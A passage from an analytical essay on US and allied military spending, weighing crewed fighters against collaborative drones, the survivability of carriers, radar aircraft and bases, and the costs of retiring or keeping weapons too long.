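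The US Air Force plans to fly crewed fighters alongside jet-powered drones called "collaborative combat aircraft", which would carry weapons and sensors. The fighter's pilot would give the drones tasks, and software would fly them. If this works, one pilot could direct several aircraft and send the cheaper ones into the most dangerous places. The plan would also keep the crewed fighter at the centre of the system, whereas RAND imagined a fleet of 950 robotic aircraft.

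The Pentagon requested about $36 billion for crewed fighters in 2027, 14 times as much as for the drones that would accompany them, according to the Congressional Research Service. The gap exists partly because the drones are new and the F-35 has been in production for years. But the Pentagon is also spending $5 billion a year to develop the F-47, a crewed fighter, which makes sense only if it expects to need pilots for decades.

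The Pentagon is less sure about large radar aircraft. It requested no money for the E-7A Wedgetail, a converted airliner that would direct air battles, after officials questioned whether such a large aircraft could survive near a strong enemy. The Senate Armed Services Committee and House appropriators each proposed about $1.5 billion to buy it anyway. The Pentagon has a good case, since Iranian missiles hit a radar aircraft in 2026. But the military still needs the work these aircraft do, and satellites may not be ready to take it over. The Pentagon is not giving up crewed radar aircraft altogether, since it also requested six E-2Ds, which are smaller.

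### Warships, carriers and bases

In 2011 Watts thought that large surface ships might no longer survive within reach of enemy missiles. The fighting in the Black Sea supports this. In April 2022 Ukrainian missiles sank the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's fleet there, and Ukraine went on to destroy or damage many other ships with missiles and sea drones, although it had almost no navy. Russia moved most of its larger ships from Crimea to ports further east, and Ukraine reopened its sea route for grain. Russian ships could still launch cruise missiles from a distance, but they could no longer blockade the coast, which was one of their main tasks.

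None of those ships was an aircraft carrier, however, and the *Moskva* was an old ship whose crew seems to have been poorly prepared for the attack. The US Navy did much better in the Red Sea, where it lost no warship to the Houthis and its carriers kept launching strikes. But it could not make the route safe enough for trade to return to normal. The Houthis sank several merchant ships, and most large shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa instead.

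Neither case properly tests Watts's forecast about carriers, because he was thinking of China. The Houthis had far fewer missiles than China and were much less able to find ships at sea. His prediction remains open, and American spending goes against it. The Pentagon requested $9.6 billion for carriers in 2027, though the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to cut almost half the money for refuelling them.

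It also requested $1.8 billion for a new "battleship" armed with guided missiles, nearly twice the amount for uncrewed ships and submarines. The ship would concentrate a great deal of firepower and money in a single target. The same Senate committee proposed cutting $1 billion from the battleship's funding and almost doubling the money for uncrewed surface vessels. That looks like the better choice while nobody knows how well large ships would survive a war with China.

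Watts's forecast about bases has proved more accurate. Ports and airfields cannot move, and in 2011 he noted that Chinese missiles could already reach Kadena, the American air base on the Japanese island of Okinawa. The 2026 war with Iran showed that even a weaker enemy could damage expensive aircraft and force the defenders to use up interceptors much faster than factories could replace them. But the attacks did not stop the American air campaign, so the bases were still useful.

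The Pentagon requested $14 billion for about 3,200 new Patriot interceptors in 2027, more than it requested for aircraft carriers. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* praises the performance of the most sophisticated American weapons in 2026 but complains that there were too few munitions. The committee also provided $500 million for passive defences against drones. That seems modest, because each Patriot interceptor costs about $4.4 million and can be used only once, while a shelter or a net can protect an aircraft repeatedly.

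### Cutting too soon and keeping too long

A force cut too soon is hard to rebuild. Vehicles can come out of storage, but crews, mechanics and commanders who know how to use them take years to train. Britain took this risk when it cancelled fighter projects, and the Marines took it when they gave up their tank battalions, although the Marines may yet prove right.

Keeping a force too long can be just as bad. Japan commissioned the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, nine days after its carrier aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor. The ship achieved very little before American carrier aircraft sank it in 1945, killing most of its crew. Its steel, fuel and sailors could have gone to the carriers and escorts that Japan badly needed.

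Suppose a tank force costs $50 billion to keep for ten years, and fighting a war without it would cost an extra $500 billion. Keeping it is worthwhile if the chance of needing it in that time is more than 10%. But if spending the same $50 billion on drones and interceptors would save $600 billion in that war, they are the better buy however likely the war is. These figures are invented, but a government needs some estimate of each to decide properly, and it can't get any of them from a count of destroyed tanks.

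Purchases are weak evidence about which weapons work, because governments buy them for other reasons too. For 2027, the Pentagon asked for one Black Hawk helicopter and the House voted for seven; it asked for five Chinooks and the House voted for twelve. In 2012 Congress gave the Army money for Abrams tanks that its leaders said they did not need, partly to keep a factory in Ohio open. Poland will build some of its K2 tanks at home. The armed services also have their own loyalties, since pilots run air forces and people who have commanded ships run navies.

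New weapons have the same problem. Boeing helped the Army manage FCS and was also one of the programme's suppliers, and drone companies now lobby for autonomous weapons as other firms do for tanks. A decision is better evidence when it goes against the interests of the people making it. Berger gave up units that his service was proud of, so his judgement deserves more weight than a request for extra money, although he also wanted to spend the savings on missiles.
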